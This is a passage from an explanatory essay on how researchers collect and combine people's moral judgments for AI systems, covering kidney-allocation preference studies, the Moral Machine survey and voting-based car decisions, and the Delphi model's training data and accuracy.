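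Boerstler and colleagues warn that this much instability makes it hard to be certain that patient A was really the majority's choice. They are right, but the small number of participants is a bigger reason for doubt. With 52 people, the margin of error on A's 52.9% is about 11 percentage points even after all the repetitions, compared with about 14 if each person had answered once. Recruiting more people would narrow the margin much faster than asking the same people again.

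### Close calls

Haste does not seem to explain why participants changed their answers. On all three contested pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6. They also had to confirm every choice in a pop-up window, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

The best predictor of stability was how close the two patients were by the participant's own weighting of the characteristics, which the researchers estimated with a Bradley-Terry model. The number of characteristics on which the patients differed did not explain much. One easy pair and all three contested pairs differed on all five, yet stability was 99% on the easy pair and at most 88% on the contested ones.

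The model gives each patient a score by multiplying each characteristic by a weight and adding up the results. The chance of choosing A over B then depends on the difference between the scores:

ln(*P*(A) / *P*(B)) = *β*₁(*A*₁ − *B*₁) + *β*₂(*A*₂ − *B*₂) + …

Here *A*₁ and *B*₁ are the two patients' values on the first characteristic, such as years of life gained, and *β*₁ is its weight. A computer finds the weights that make the person's choices most probable, so nobody has to state their weights. This amounts to minimising the same cross-entropy used to train a model on moral labels.

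Suppose someone ignores obesity and working hours, and gives a weight of 0.3 to each year of life gained, 1.2 to each dependent and 0.45 to each year on the waiting list. In the first contested pair, patient A would gain five more years and has one more dependent, but has waited two fewer years. The difference in scores is 5 × 0.3 + 1.2 − 2 × 0.45 = 1.8, so the chance of choosing A is 1 / (1 + *e*^−1.8), or 86%. In the second easy pair, A would gain ten more years and has one more dependent, and both have waited equally long. The difference is 4.2, so the chance of choosing A is 98.5%.

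These are close to the observed stability figures, although this imaginary person's weights never change. The model assumes some randomness in every choice, which matters only when the scores are close. A person can therefore give different answers on different days without any change in values. The ratios between the weights describe the person's priorities, and their overall size describes how consistently the person acts on them, so doubling all the weights would leave the priorities the same but raise the 86% to 97%.

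Across the contested pairs, people answered more consistently when their fitted weights put the two patients further apart (a correlation of 0.43). This makes it harder to design a questionnaire. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls reveal the most about how someone trades one consideration against another, but a single answer to a close call is also the least reliable.

Some questionnaires are designed to ask about close calls. In active learning, a program uses the answers so far to pick the next question likely to be most informative. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested this on simulated people in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. When the weights were fixed and only the answers to close calls varied, one method, Bayesian active learning, still needed fewer questions than random selection. When the weights fluctuated, active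 learning helped only if the fluctuations were small. If the weights changed drastically and there were many characteristics to consider, it did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse, because it had chosen questions based on weights that no longer applied.

### Do the weights change too?

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and used these models to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions predicted the same choice for 80% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people.

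That comparison probably makes people look less consistent than they are. The researchers built each model of a stranger from all of that person's sessions, but each model of a single session from at most 60 answers, and models fitted to little data differ by chance. To allow for this, they answered the same questions by applying a fixed rule perfectly consistently, and found that models of separate sessions agreed on 89% of pairs. The gap between 89% and 80% is better evidence that real people were inconsistent. But the fixed rule used the characteristics in strict order, starting with waiting time, so it may be easier to recover from 60 answers than a person's attempt to balance five considerations.

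Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem more closely, and with far more participants, in *Moral Change or Noise?* Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in three to five sessions. Participants compared patients described by eight characteristics, including past violent crimes and alcohol consumption. They departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Their choices were most stable when seven characteristics favoured the same patient, and less stable when the characteristics were evenly divided.

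The researchers also measured model stability, which is how much two models of the same person, each fitted to a different session, agree on 10,000 random pairs. The measure is essentially Cohen's kappa, with the two models in place of two annotators. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

They then divided participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups.

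| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few characteristics, and fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more, then also simplified |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many characteristics |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most, with shifting weights |

"Unstable" means less stable than the typical participant, so about half the people had to count as unstable on each measure, however consistent they were. The shifting weights in the last group are also hard to interpret. Keswani and colleagues measured the shift by adding up squared changes from session to session. That total cannot fall, so its rise over time is not evidence of a trend. And someone who answers many close calls at random will produce different fitted weights each session even if their values stay the same.

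The researchers also fitted a model to one session and checked how well it predicted the person's later answers. For the least stable group, errors became more frequent over time, and the increase was clear for three of the four sessions used for training. Random variation around fixed weights would make a model wrong at a constant rate, so something was changing. These people may have been revising their priorities, or they may have been getting tired and answering more carelessly. A developer would want to follow the new answers if they reflected revised priorities, but ignore them if they came from fatigue.

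Instability also limits how accurate any model can be. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each participant's answers, using a version of the Bradley-Terry approach. These networks made 16 more mistakes per 100 predictions for the least stable group than for the most stable. A single language model trained on everybody's answers had a smaller gap, 5 per 100, but it made more mistakes than the individual networks in every group.

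Some of those 16 extra mistakes are unavoidable. If someone picks patient A 80% of the time, a model that always predicts A will be wrong about 20% of the time, and no model that sees only the two patients can do better. Yet A may be the answer this person wants the model to give. A test that compares each prediction with a single answer therefore penalises a model for failing to reproduce the person's lapses.

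### From weights to transplants

Fitted weights could affect who gets a kidney. Many patients have a relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, these pairs trade donors so each patient receives a kidney from another patient's relative. A program looks for a set of trades that produces the most transplants, and often more than one set does.

Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can trade with either of the others but not both, so one patient will be left out. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used the public's moral judgments to break ties like this. They never let a patient's priority reduce the total number of transplants.

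The researchers first asked 100 people which characteristics a policy ought to consider and which it ought not to. Age was the most popular, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although they had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. The researchers then described eight patients, one for each combination of age (30 or 70), drinking (once a month or five times a day) and general health (otherwise healthy or skin cancer in remission). A new group of 289 people compared all 28 pairs of patients.

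The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer won 77%. A healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won 56%, and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer won 44%. The researchers estimated weights from the pooled answers and used them in simulated exchanges. The weights made a large difference to some patients, mainly those whose combination of blood types makes them hard to match. But changing the exact weights made little difference as long as the eight patients stayed in the same order.

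This result makes some kinds of instability less serious. If people waver over how much more priority the healthy 30-year-old deserves than everyone else, the ranking and the transplants stay the same. But wavering over the middle of the ranking could change who is left out. Freedman and colleagues asked each person about each pair only once, so their data cannot show how much of the support for those middle positions would remain in a second survey. They presented their study as a proof of concept and said that a real policy would need to involve doctors, patients and policymakers.

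### What the weights leave out

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about how they would allocate kidneys. Many described something like a scoring system, and many felt that weighing up characteristics was the strategy that fitted them best, although they could not give precise weights. But half of them also used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent.

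One participant thought it mattered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether one child suffers it or two. A model that uses only the difference in the number of dependents treats "one against none" and "two against one" as the same. For this person, it will give dependents an intermediate weight, which is too low for the first comparison and too high for the second. The person may be consistent, but the model will mispredict some of their answers and may attribute those answers to randomness.

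Others gave a characteristic more or less weight depending on the rest of the case. Two said that dependents mattered only if they, or the patient, were young. Another gave more weight to waiting time in one comparison because the patients were otherwise so similar. More flexible models can learn patterns like these, but they need more answers and are harder for the person to check.

Four of the 20 participants changed an earlier opinion during the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not count, but when comparing a specific pair of patients, began to treat it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said that more information might change them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may fill in missing details differently on different occasions, which could make the same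 person's answers vary. An annotator might imagine an elderly dependent as frail one week and fairly independent the next. This instability looks like carelessness in the data, but a more detailed question would reduce it.

### Which of a person's answers should count?

Suppose someone has compared the same two patients ten times, choosing A six times and B four times. A developer who wants one answer from this person could use several rules, and the order of the choices can help decide between them. If the first six choices were all A and the last four all B, the person has probably changed their mind. Only two of the 210 possible orders of six As and four Bs switch just once, so random variation would rarely produce this pattern. A mixed sequence such as ABAABABBAA looks much more like the choices of someone who finds the decision close.

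**The latest answer** is the natural choice after a clean switch. People are normally entitled to revise their views, and someone who now prefers B would reasonably object to a system that kept acting on their old view. Some training methods already give recent choices more weight. But when a person is wavering, the latest answer is no more informative than any earlier one. If they make their usual choice 80% of the time, the latest answer will differ from it 20% of the time.

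Later answers can also be worse. The most stable participants in the kidney study relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants might have been working out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are better, or they might have been tired and making less effort, in which case a developer should prefer the earlier ones. A developer can't tell which explanation is right from the choices alone.

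**The average**, or the most common answer, works best when answers vary at random. With the same 80% consistency, the majority of five independent answers matches the usual choice 94% of the time. If the person has really changed their mind, however, it still counts the view they gave up. Averaging fitted weights can also produce a compromise that the person never used and might not accept, for example if they decided purely by years of life gained one week and purely by waiting time the next.

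**The answer held after reflection** has more moral authority if reflection improves judgment. The evidence that it does is mixed. Asking philosophers and other academics to reflect did not detectably reduce the influence of case order on their judgments. The kidney participants took longer over their less typical answers, but this doesn't show that thinking made them less reliable, since hard questions both take longer and produce more changes. In the interviews, explaining a view sometimes led people to abandon it, as reflection is supposed to allow. But they might have changed their minds again with another hour to think, so a developer who uses this rule also has to decide when reflection is finished.

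In practice, researchers could show people their own conflicting answers and ask which they want to keep. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out inconsistencies to people who seem to want to consider every case in detail. This could reveal whether someone had changed their mind, made a slip or thought the two patients equally deserving. It could also pressure people to appear consistent, as when respondents matched their second trolley rating to their first.

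Keeping **the answer backed by reasons** would help separate a considered change from a passing mood. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot explain why people change their answers, and recommend collecting their reasons as well. But reasons would not settle every case. In the trolley survey, people who reported changing their minds through thought or discussion accounted for only about a fifth of the crossings. If neither of two conflicting answers came with a new reason, the only ground for keeping the first is that it came first. People can also find a plausible reason for whichever patient they chose. A reason is more informative if it predicts their choices in other cases, for example if someone who cites waiting time also favours other patients who have waited longer.

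Recording no answer may be accurate for someone who is evenly split. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who regards two patients as equally deserving may choose A one day and B the next while following the same strategy. Recording either choice as this person's view would invent a preference. A hospital still has to give the kidney to someone, and the patients care who gets it, so the hospital would need another way to decide, such as a lottery or a further medical criterion.

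None of these rules suits every person. For the easy pairs, a developer's choice of rule hardly matters, because people gave the same answer about 99% of the time. For the contested pairs, it seems best to use the most common answer when someone's choices fluctuate without a pattern, the latest answer when the person has made a lasting switch and can explain it, and to record no preference when the choices are evenly split. This policy requires several dated answers from each person, but most surveys collect only one.

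### Letting people decline to choose

When a survey forces people who are unsure to choose, their answers look like preferences. Researchers can avoid this by letting people decline to choose. McElfresh and colleagues studied indecision this way in 2021, and Boerstler and colleagues cite that work as a possible way to handle unstable answers. Dickerson and colleagues returned to indecision over kidney patients in 2025.

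A small change to the Bradley-Terry model can accommodate a third answer. Let *d* be the difference between the patients' scores, and let *t* be the margin that a person needs before choosing. One simple version is

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*t* − *d*)) and *P*(B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*t* + *d*)),

with the remaining probability going to "neither". If *d* is 0.2 and *t* is 1, the person chooses A 31% of the time, B 23% of the time and neither 46% of the time. Under a forced choice (*t* = 0), the same person would choose A 55% of the time, and someone reading the data might take this for a slight but real preference. If *d* is 4.2, as in the easy pair above, the person declines only about 3% of the time. So the extra option costs little information on easy questions and prevents misleading labels on hard ones.

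"Neither" can still mean different things. One person may think the patients have equal claims, while another may be unable to compare ten extra years of life with a dependent's need for care. A follow-up question can help distinguish these two people. If patient A's expected gain is increased by one year, somebody who thought the claims exactly equal should now choose A, while somebody who could not compare them will probably still be unable to choose. A third person may simply need more information, as several people in the interviews did. A lottery seems fair for patients with equal claims, but it would be a poor response to a missing fact that the hospital could look up.

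People may also decline to choose because the choice is painful. One interviewee picked a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Such a person might decline if given the option, despite having a clear preference. Researchers could check by asking again without that option. Someone who then consistently picks the same patient probably had a preference when they declined.

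### Correcting for ignorance and bias

A more ambitious approach is to estimate what a person would judge if they knew the relevant facts and were free of bias, and to use that judgment instead of the answers they gave. Keswani and colleagues make a related distinction between legitimate changes in judgment, which a system should follow, and changes caused by fatigue, lapses of attention or cognitive biases, which it should ignore.

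Some corrections are easy to justify. If a participant tends to favour whichever patient appears on the left, a developer can add a constant to the Bradley-Terry equation to represent that tendency, then leave it out when making predictions. A patient's position on the screen is irrelevant to who should get a kidney. Ignorance is also fairly easy to correct when the missing fact is known. Before the interviews, participants learned that people on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and some then gave weight to waiting time only once a patient had reached that range. Without this fact, the same people would have made less informed judgments.

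Deciding which influences count as biases is harder. A developer could ask people which characteristics should be irrelevant, then remove any weight their choices gave those characteristics. But the interviewee who first dismissed the ability to work later saw it as a sign of quality of life, and this method would have removed that considered revision as though it were a prejudice. To correct one of a person's judgments with another, the developer still has to decide which is more trustworthy.

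The safest corrections are probably those that people would accept for themselves. Some interviewees worried that they valued patients with dependents too highly, in some cases because they were parents themselves, and hoped that an AI system could be more objective. With their agreement, a developer could reduce the weight that their judgments give to dependents. But others thought it right to give patients with dependents priority, and removing that weight from their judgments would overrule them on a moral question.

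## The Moral Machine: averaging the views of millions about self-driving cars

Millions of people answered about a dozen questions each on the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, whereas the kidney researchers asked a small number of people the same questions many times. Visitors to the site decided what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone will die whatever it does. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported on 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. An overlapping team used answers from the same site to build a system that chooses for the car.

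### Thirteen crashes

In one scenario, two elderly men and an elderly woman are crossing the road against the signal. The car can either stay on course and kill them, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer.

A session contained 13 scenarios. Twelve tested six contrasts, twice each: humans against pets, more people against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against large, and high against low social status. The thirteenth was entirely random. The site also varied whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible scenarios, so visitors almost never saw the same one twice. The site therefore collected a lot of data on how people disagree with each other, but almost none on whether the same person would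 judge a scenario the same way again.

Awad and colleagues checked whether a scenario's position in the session mattered, and found similar preferences from the first scenario to the thirteenth. That is reassuring about the averages, but it doesn't rule out the kind of order effect that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers. Because the site shuffled the scenarios, their order could have swayed different visitors in opposite directions, and these effects would cancel out in the averages.

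The visitors chose to take part, and they were not typical of their countries. Of the 492,921 who filled in an optional survey, most were men, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American answers by age, sex, income and education to match the US population, the preferences kept the same direction and order, apart from the very weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. But this reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who visit a website about self-driving cars and people who don't.

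### What most visitors chose

For each contrast, the researchers calculated how much more likely visitors were to spare one kind of character than the other. The gap between young and old was 0.49. Each of these scenarios set a younger group against an older one, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and visitors must have spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The gap between staying on course and swerving was only 0.06, or 53% to 47%.

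The three strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare women, fit people, people of higher status and people crossing legally. The measured strength of these preferences depends partly on the scenarios. Awad and colleagues expected that several would roughly halve if they gave equal weight to scenarios with similar people on both sides.

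Age, gender, education, income, politics and religion made little difference. None changed any preference by as much as 0.1, and none split visitors into groups with opposite preferences. For instance, both men and women tended to spare female characters, though women did so more strongly. But individuals can disagree even when group averages are similar. As with the 60/40 split over the teacher, the 75% could come from disagreement, instability or both.

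### Three groups of countries

The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar preferences. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** many East Asian and Islamic countries, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, together with France and some places with French influence.

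The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women.

Some differences between countries' preferences correlated with economic and cultural differences. Visitors from more individualistic countries more strongly favoured the young (a correlation of 0.43) and the larger group (0.50). Those from countries with greater income inequality more strongly favoured people of high status (0.41), and those from countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally (about 0.3).

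Some of the variation between countries must be noise. A country with 101 respondents supplied roughly 200 decisions about age, so its gap in favour of the young has a margin of error of about 0.12. Across the 87 countries with data on individualism, that gap ran from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so an error of that size could move a country with few respondents across much of the range. However, the clusters resemble an independent map of cultural values, which chance alone would be unlikely to produce.

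Even a gap of 0.4 means visitors spared the young 70% of the time. Countries at both ends of that range would therefore choose the young if age were the only difference. They would disagree in mixed cases, such as one young person crossing illegally against two older people crossing legally.

### A model for every voter

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argued that a machine can make ethical decisions without agreed principles if it combines people's opinions. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that the proposal went beyond the Moral Machine site's original purpose of describing people's preferences. The proposal has four steps.

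1. **Collect comparisons.** The researchers used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 voters, about 14 each. They described each option with 23 numbers, including how many of each of 20 types of character it involved, whether they were passengers, and whether they were crossing legally.
2. **Fit a model to each voter.** The model is a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model used for the kidney choices. For a voter with weights *β*, it gives the chance of preferring option *x* to option *z* as Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*)). Here *β* · (*x* − *z*) is the difference in the two options' scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%.
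3. **Average the weights.** Adding up all the voters' weights and dividing by the number of voters produces one summary model.
4. **Choose.** In a new crash, the car scores each available option with the summary weights and takes the highest.

The third step saves time, since a car can't consult a million models in a split second. Noothigattu and colleagues intended the fourth step only as a last resort, for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

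Fourteen answers can't determine 23 weights, because many different sets of weights will usually fit them equally well. The researchers tested the second step on 20 simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 characteristics, the fitted models picked the right winner from five options 74.6% of the time when each voter gave 30 answers, and 88.2% of the time when each gave 100. The researchers accepted that 14 answers might be too few, and pointed to later work that assumes all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each person's model. They also accepted that some visitors might be poorly informed or hasty, but expected much of this noise to cancel out across so many voters, although a misunderstanding shared by most visitors would not.

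Averaging also gives some voters more influence than others. As the kidney studies showed, the overall size of a person's weights reflects how consistently they act on their priorities. If one voter has weights (2, 0) and a less consistent voter has weights (0, 1), the average is (1, 0.5), so the first voter's priority counts twice as much. With 14 answers per voter, the size of the fitted weights depends heavily on chance and on which scenarios came up, so it is a poor basis for giving people who waver less say, even if they should have less.

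### What the guarantee assumes

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, so a developer would normally have to defend the choice of rule. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that their system avoids this problem. Its highest-scoring option wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up someone's ranking, a group that includes most familiar rules.

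The proof assumes that the ballots come from a single model with one typical score for each option, and that voters differ from those scores only by independent random variation. It covers two similar models of that variation. The summary model is built to meet this assumption, but a real population might not meet it.

Suppose 60% of voters have weights (1, 0) and 40% have weights (0, 1). Option A scores 1 higher than option B on the first characteristic and 2 lower on the second. Ignoring random errors, 60% of voters prefer A, so it would win a majority vote. But the average weights are (0.6, 0.4), which put A behind by 0.2, so the car would choose B. The theorem still holds for the summary model, but that model no longer matches the voters.

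To test how often such mismatches occur, the researchers compared the summary model's choice with the winner of a Borda count in 3,000 cases. A Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot, and the ballots here came from a random sample of the individual models. The two methods agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten, so averaging lost little information. But these figures don't show that the system chose what the voters would have chosen, because both methods relied on the same fitted models and any faults in those models would affect both.

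A single set of scores does prevent one kind of contradiction. Suppose half of the voters rank five options *x, u, v, y, w* and the other half rank them *y, w, x, u, v*. Under a Borda count *x* wins, but if *u* and *v* are removed, *y* wins, although no voter has changed their ranking of the remaining options. The summary model would never switch from *x* to *y* because two losing options were removed.

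### How often does a minority win?

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging gives a minority less than its share of the decisions. They imagined two groups of voters, with identical weights within each group, and gave every voter's weights the same overall size. They then calculated how often the average matches the minority's choice when the groups disagree.

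Suppose 70% of voters care only about the first characteristic, with weights (1, 0), and 30% care only about the second, with weights (0, 1). The average is (0.7, 0.3). When the two groups disagree, the majority's preferred option is ahead by *a* on the first characteristic and behind by *b* on the second. It wins if 0.7*a* is greater than 0.3*b*. If *a* is 1, the majority's option wins when *b* is 2, since 0.7 is more than 0.6, but loses when *b* is 3, since 0.7 is less than 0.9.

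To find the minority's share, draw each contested case as an arrow that goes *a* across and *b* up. The arrows point anywhere from 0° (only the first characteristic differs) to 90° (only the second does). The majority wins every case below 66.8°, the angle at which *b* is 7/3 of *a*. If the arrows are spread evenly, the majority wins 66.8/90 of them, or 74%, and the minority wins 26%. In general, the minority's share of contested cases is

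(angle between the average and the majority's weights) / (angle between the two groups' weights),

which here is 23.2° / 90°.

The shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. At 60° they disagree on a third of all cases, at 90° on half, and at 150° on five sixths. The formula gives the following shares.

| Minority's share of voters | Wins at 60° | Wins at 90° | Wins at 150° |
|---|---|---|---|
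| 10% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| 20% | 18% | 16% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 26% | 13% |
| 40% | 39% | 37% | 26% |

If the groups' weights were exactly opposite, the minority would never win.

How unfair this is depends on what averaging is compared with. Averaging gives the minority more than a vote on each case would, because the same 70% would win every vote. A proportional share isn't obviously the right standard. If the minority wanted cars to spare rich people over poor ones, few people would say it should get its way in 30% of the disputed crashes.

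The calculation also depends on an even spread of cases, which real crashes might not have. The Moral Machine's voters evidently did not divide into two blocs at right angles. The summary model's choice differed from the winner of the vote in under 2% of two-option cases, so on this data averaging worked almost like majority voting.

### Saying something other than what you think

So far we have assumed that everyone reports their weights honestly. Feffer and colleagues also proved that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average exactly match the majority's true weights.

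In the 70/30 example, the majority would claim weights of about (0.90, −0.43), in effect pretending to dislike what the minority wants. Multiplying by 0.7 gives (0.63, −0.30), and adding the minority's 0.3 × (0, 1) gives (0.63, 0). The average now points in the majority's true direction, so the minority wins no contested cases.

The minority can exaggerate too, but it has much less to gain. If the majority stays honest, the minority's best false report turns the average by 25.4° instead of 23.2°, which raises its share of contested cases from 26% to 28%. If the majority is already exaggerating, the minority can do no better than report its honest view, (0, 1). Neither side then has a reason to change its report, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every contested case in any equilibrium where groups don't randomise their reports. If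 a 30% minority's weights are more than about 155° from the majority's, no such equilibrium exists, and at least one side can always do better by changing its report.

I doubt that this happened on the website. Visitors clicked on pictures instead of stating weights, and had little reason to mislead. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that voters need not coordinate, as long as they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Yet one voter among 1.3 million can hardly move the average, so few people would bother to work out the best false answer. The danger is greater with a small panel whose members have something at stake. Some of Noothigattu's team worked on a similar system for a food charity in Pittsburgh, in which a few dozen people, including representatives of organisations that receive the food, voted on where donations should go.

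One way to remove the incentive to lie is to draw a voter at random and use that person's weights. A 30% minority would then win 30% of contested cases on average. But whether a passenger survived would depend on whose name came up, and critics object that such lotteries leave too much to chance.

### Did the forced choice create the preferences?

The site always required visitors to save one group and kill the other. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray argued that this format produced the apparent preference for treating people unequally. Visitors could not say that the car should treat both groups equally, as Cosmos magazine's *How morally egalitarian are we?* pointed out. Bigman and Gray ran several studies with a revised format and found that people wanted equal treatment.

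The Moral Machine's figures limit how much this explanation can account for. If people who favour equal treatment click at random when they have to choose, they spare the young and the old equally often, so the whole gap of 0.49 must come from everyone else. Even if everyone else always spared the young, they would have to account for at least 49% of the choices. That leaves at most 51% for people who favour equal treatment, so random clicking could hide at most a slim majority for equality.

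An overwhelming majority for the young is still possible if people who favour equality lean that way when forced to choose, which seems quite likely. Someone can think that a car should ignore age and still click on the child when the only alternative is the old man. The version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows "neither" as an answer predicts the same pattern. If this explanation is right, both results are real, because the Moral Machine measured which way people lean, while Bigman and Gray measured whether they want a car to act on that preference.

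A revised format can influence answers too. Some people may pick "treat them equally" because it sounds respectable and spares them an unpleasant choice. That answer also doesn't tell a car with failed brakes where to go. The car could stay on course, choose at random or save the larger group, all without considering who the people are. Researchers would have to ask respondents which of these they mean.

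Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) replied in the same journal with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, starting from their original claim that policymakers would benefit from knowing what citizens prefer. That claim can be true whichever format is better, but a policymaker would get opposite advice about age depending on the format used.

### A rule that does not depend on the vote

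In 2017, before the Moral Machine results came out, a German ethics commission proposed rules for automated driving. As Awad and colleagues describe them, one rule gives human life priority over animal life, which matches what visitors wanted. Another prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the visitors' strongest preferences. The same rule leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save more. The commission also said that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those not involved.

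The prohibition applies regardless of what the public prefers. Awad and colleagues warned that a government adopting such a rule would have to explain it and would face a backlash when a car killed children to save adults, but they did not claim that policymakers must follow the public. Their warning is based on the forced choices, so it may overstate the backlash if Bigman and Gray are right.

Averaging can't produce a rule like the commission's even when most voters want one. Suppose 60% of voters think age should have no weight and 40% give the young an advantage of 1. The average is 0.4 in favour of the young, so the car always spares the younger person when two options differ only in age. Voting separately on each crash wouldn't help, because the 60% would have no preference between the options and the other 40% would decide the result. To count the majority's view, someone has to ask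 voters which characteristics the car may consider at all. Freedman and colleagues asked people this kind of question about kidney patients before estimating any weights.

The commission's rule would be easy to add to the voting system, because a developer could give every human character the same weight and still let the car save the larger group. Noothigattu and colleagues asked whether gender and profession should help decide who lives, and hoped that later versions would include ethical and legal principles. They claimed only that their system could make "credible" decisions, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that a credible decision is not necessarily an ethical one. It adds that leaving race and ethnicity out of the scenarios was an ethical choice. The site's designers had therefore excluded some personal features from the vote, and the commission's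 rule does the same for age.

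## Delphi: a model trained to give the crowd's moral verdict

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a model trained to judge almost any everyday action described in a sentence. The Moral Machine's voting system, by contrast, could only judge car crashes described by 23 numbers. Delphi outputs "It's good" for "helping a friend" and "It's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". The researchers, mostly from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, put Delphi online in October 2021, and visitors sent it more than four million queries.

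### Where the judgments came from

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi's original training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, by combining five existing datasets with a total of 1.67 million examples.

| Source dataset | What people had supplied | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Short rules, such as that running the blender at 5am is rude | 86.7% |
| Moral Stories | Stories in which a character follows or breaks a rule | 8.6% |
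| Scruples | Choices of the less ethical of two actions | 1.7% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Ratings of whether online posts are offensive | 1.7% |
| ETHICS | Verdicts on short, clear scenarios | 1.3% |

The data contained far fewer human judgments than examples. The researchers turned Social Chemistry's roughly 292,000 rules into 1.45 million examples, about five per rule, by rephrasing actions as questions, adding background from the original situation and varying the grammar. They also used a program to reverse rules, so that "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" became "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and the correct response to the reversed rule was "no, it is kind".

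The researchers kept each dataset's judgments as they were, without a new vote. If two people had written conflicting rules about similar actions, both rules would have stayed in. For Moral Stories, crowdworkers had written one action that followed a given rule and one that broke it, and the Norm Bank labels the first "good" and the second "bad". These labels are not really verdicts, because nobody needed to read the finished story and judge it.

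For a later version, Delphi+, the researchers deliberately kept some disagreement. They took about 78,000 queries from the website, asked at least three annotators to check Delphi's answer to each, and trained on all the annotators' responses, including conflicting ones. This has the same effect as training on soft labels. But the website still gave each visitor a single verdict.

### What 92.8% measures

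Delphi is built on a version of T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), that had already been given extra training on commonsense questions. For each action, it outputs a class, which is good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual), and a short phrase such as "it's rude". It can also output agreement or disagreement with a moral statement.

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi is correct 92.8% of the time. This figure is the average of two tests in which three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's phrases was plausible, and the majority decided. Raters can find "it's rude" plausible even if they wouldn't have said it themselves, so the test is easier than predicting people's own answers. The researchers compare the 92.8% with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model of the time, but that score comes from a different test, in which GPT-3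 had to pick a class without seeing any examples. GPT-3 scored 82.8% when the researchers showed it 30 examples and had crowdworkers rate its phrases too.

Delphi chose the right one of the three classes 80.4% of the time. If "good" and "discretionary" count as the same answer, the figure rises to 93.5%, so about two thirds of its errors came from confusing those two classes. Jiang and colleagues consider this boundary unclear, since eating apples is good but not much of a moral achievement. The distinction matters a great deal for a contested action, though, because Delphi takes a side when it calls the action "good" rather than "discretionary".

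Delphi handles many changes of context well. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On 259 hand-written cases of this kind, it was right 89% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-3 at its best. But small changes that shouldn't matter can flip its answer. It rates practising drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rates torturing a cat in secret as cruel but torturing one "if others don't see it" as okay, and genocide as wrong but genocide "if it creates jobs" as okay.

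Some of Delphi's contradictions might come from training on rules pooled from thousands of people. In the war study, answers pooled from many participants were far less consistent than most individuals' own answers. Pooling can't explain Delphi's answers about the drums or the genocide, since presumably no group of annotators holds those views. Jiang and colleagues say that a model like Delphi often has no mechanism to keep its answers consistent.

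### The best score a single verdict can get

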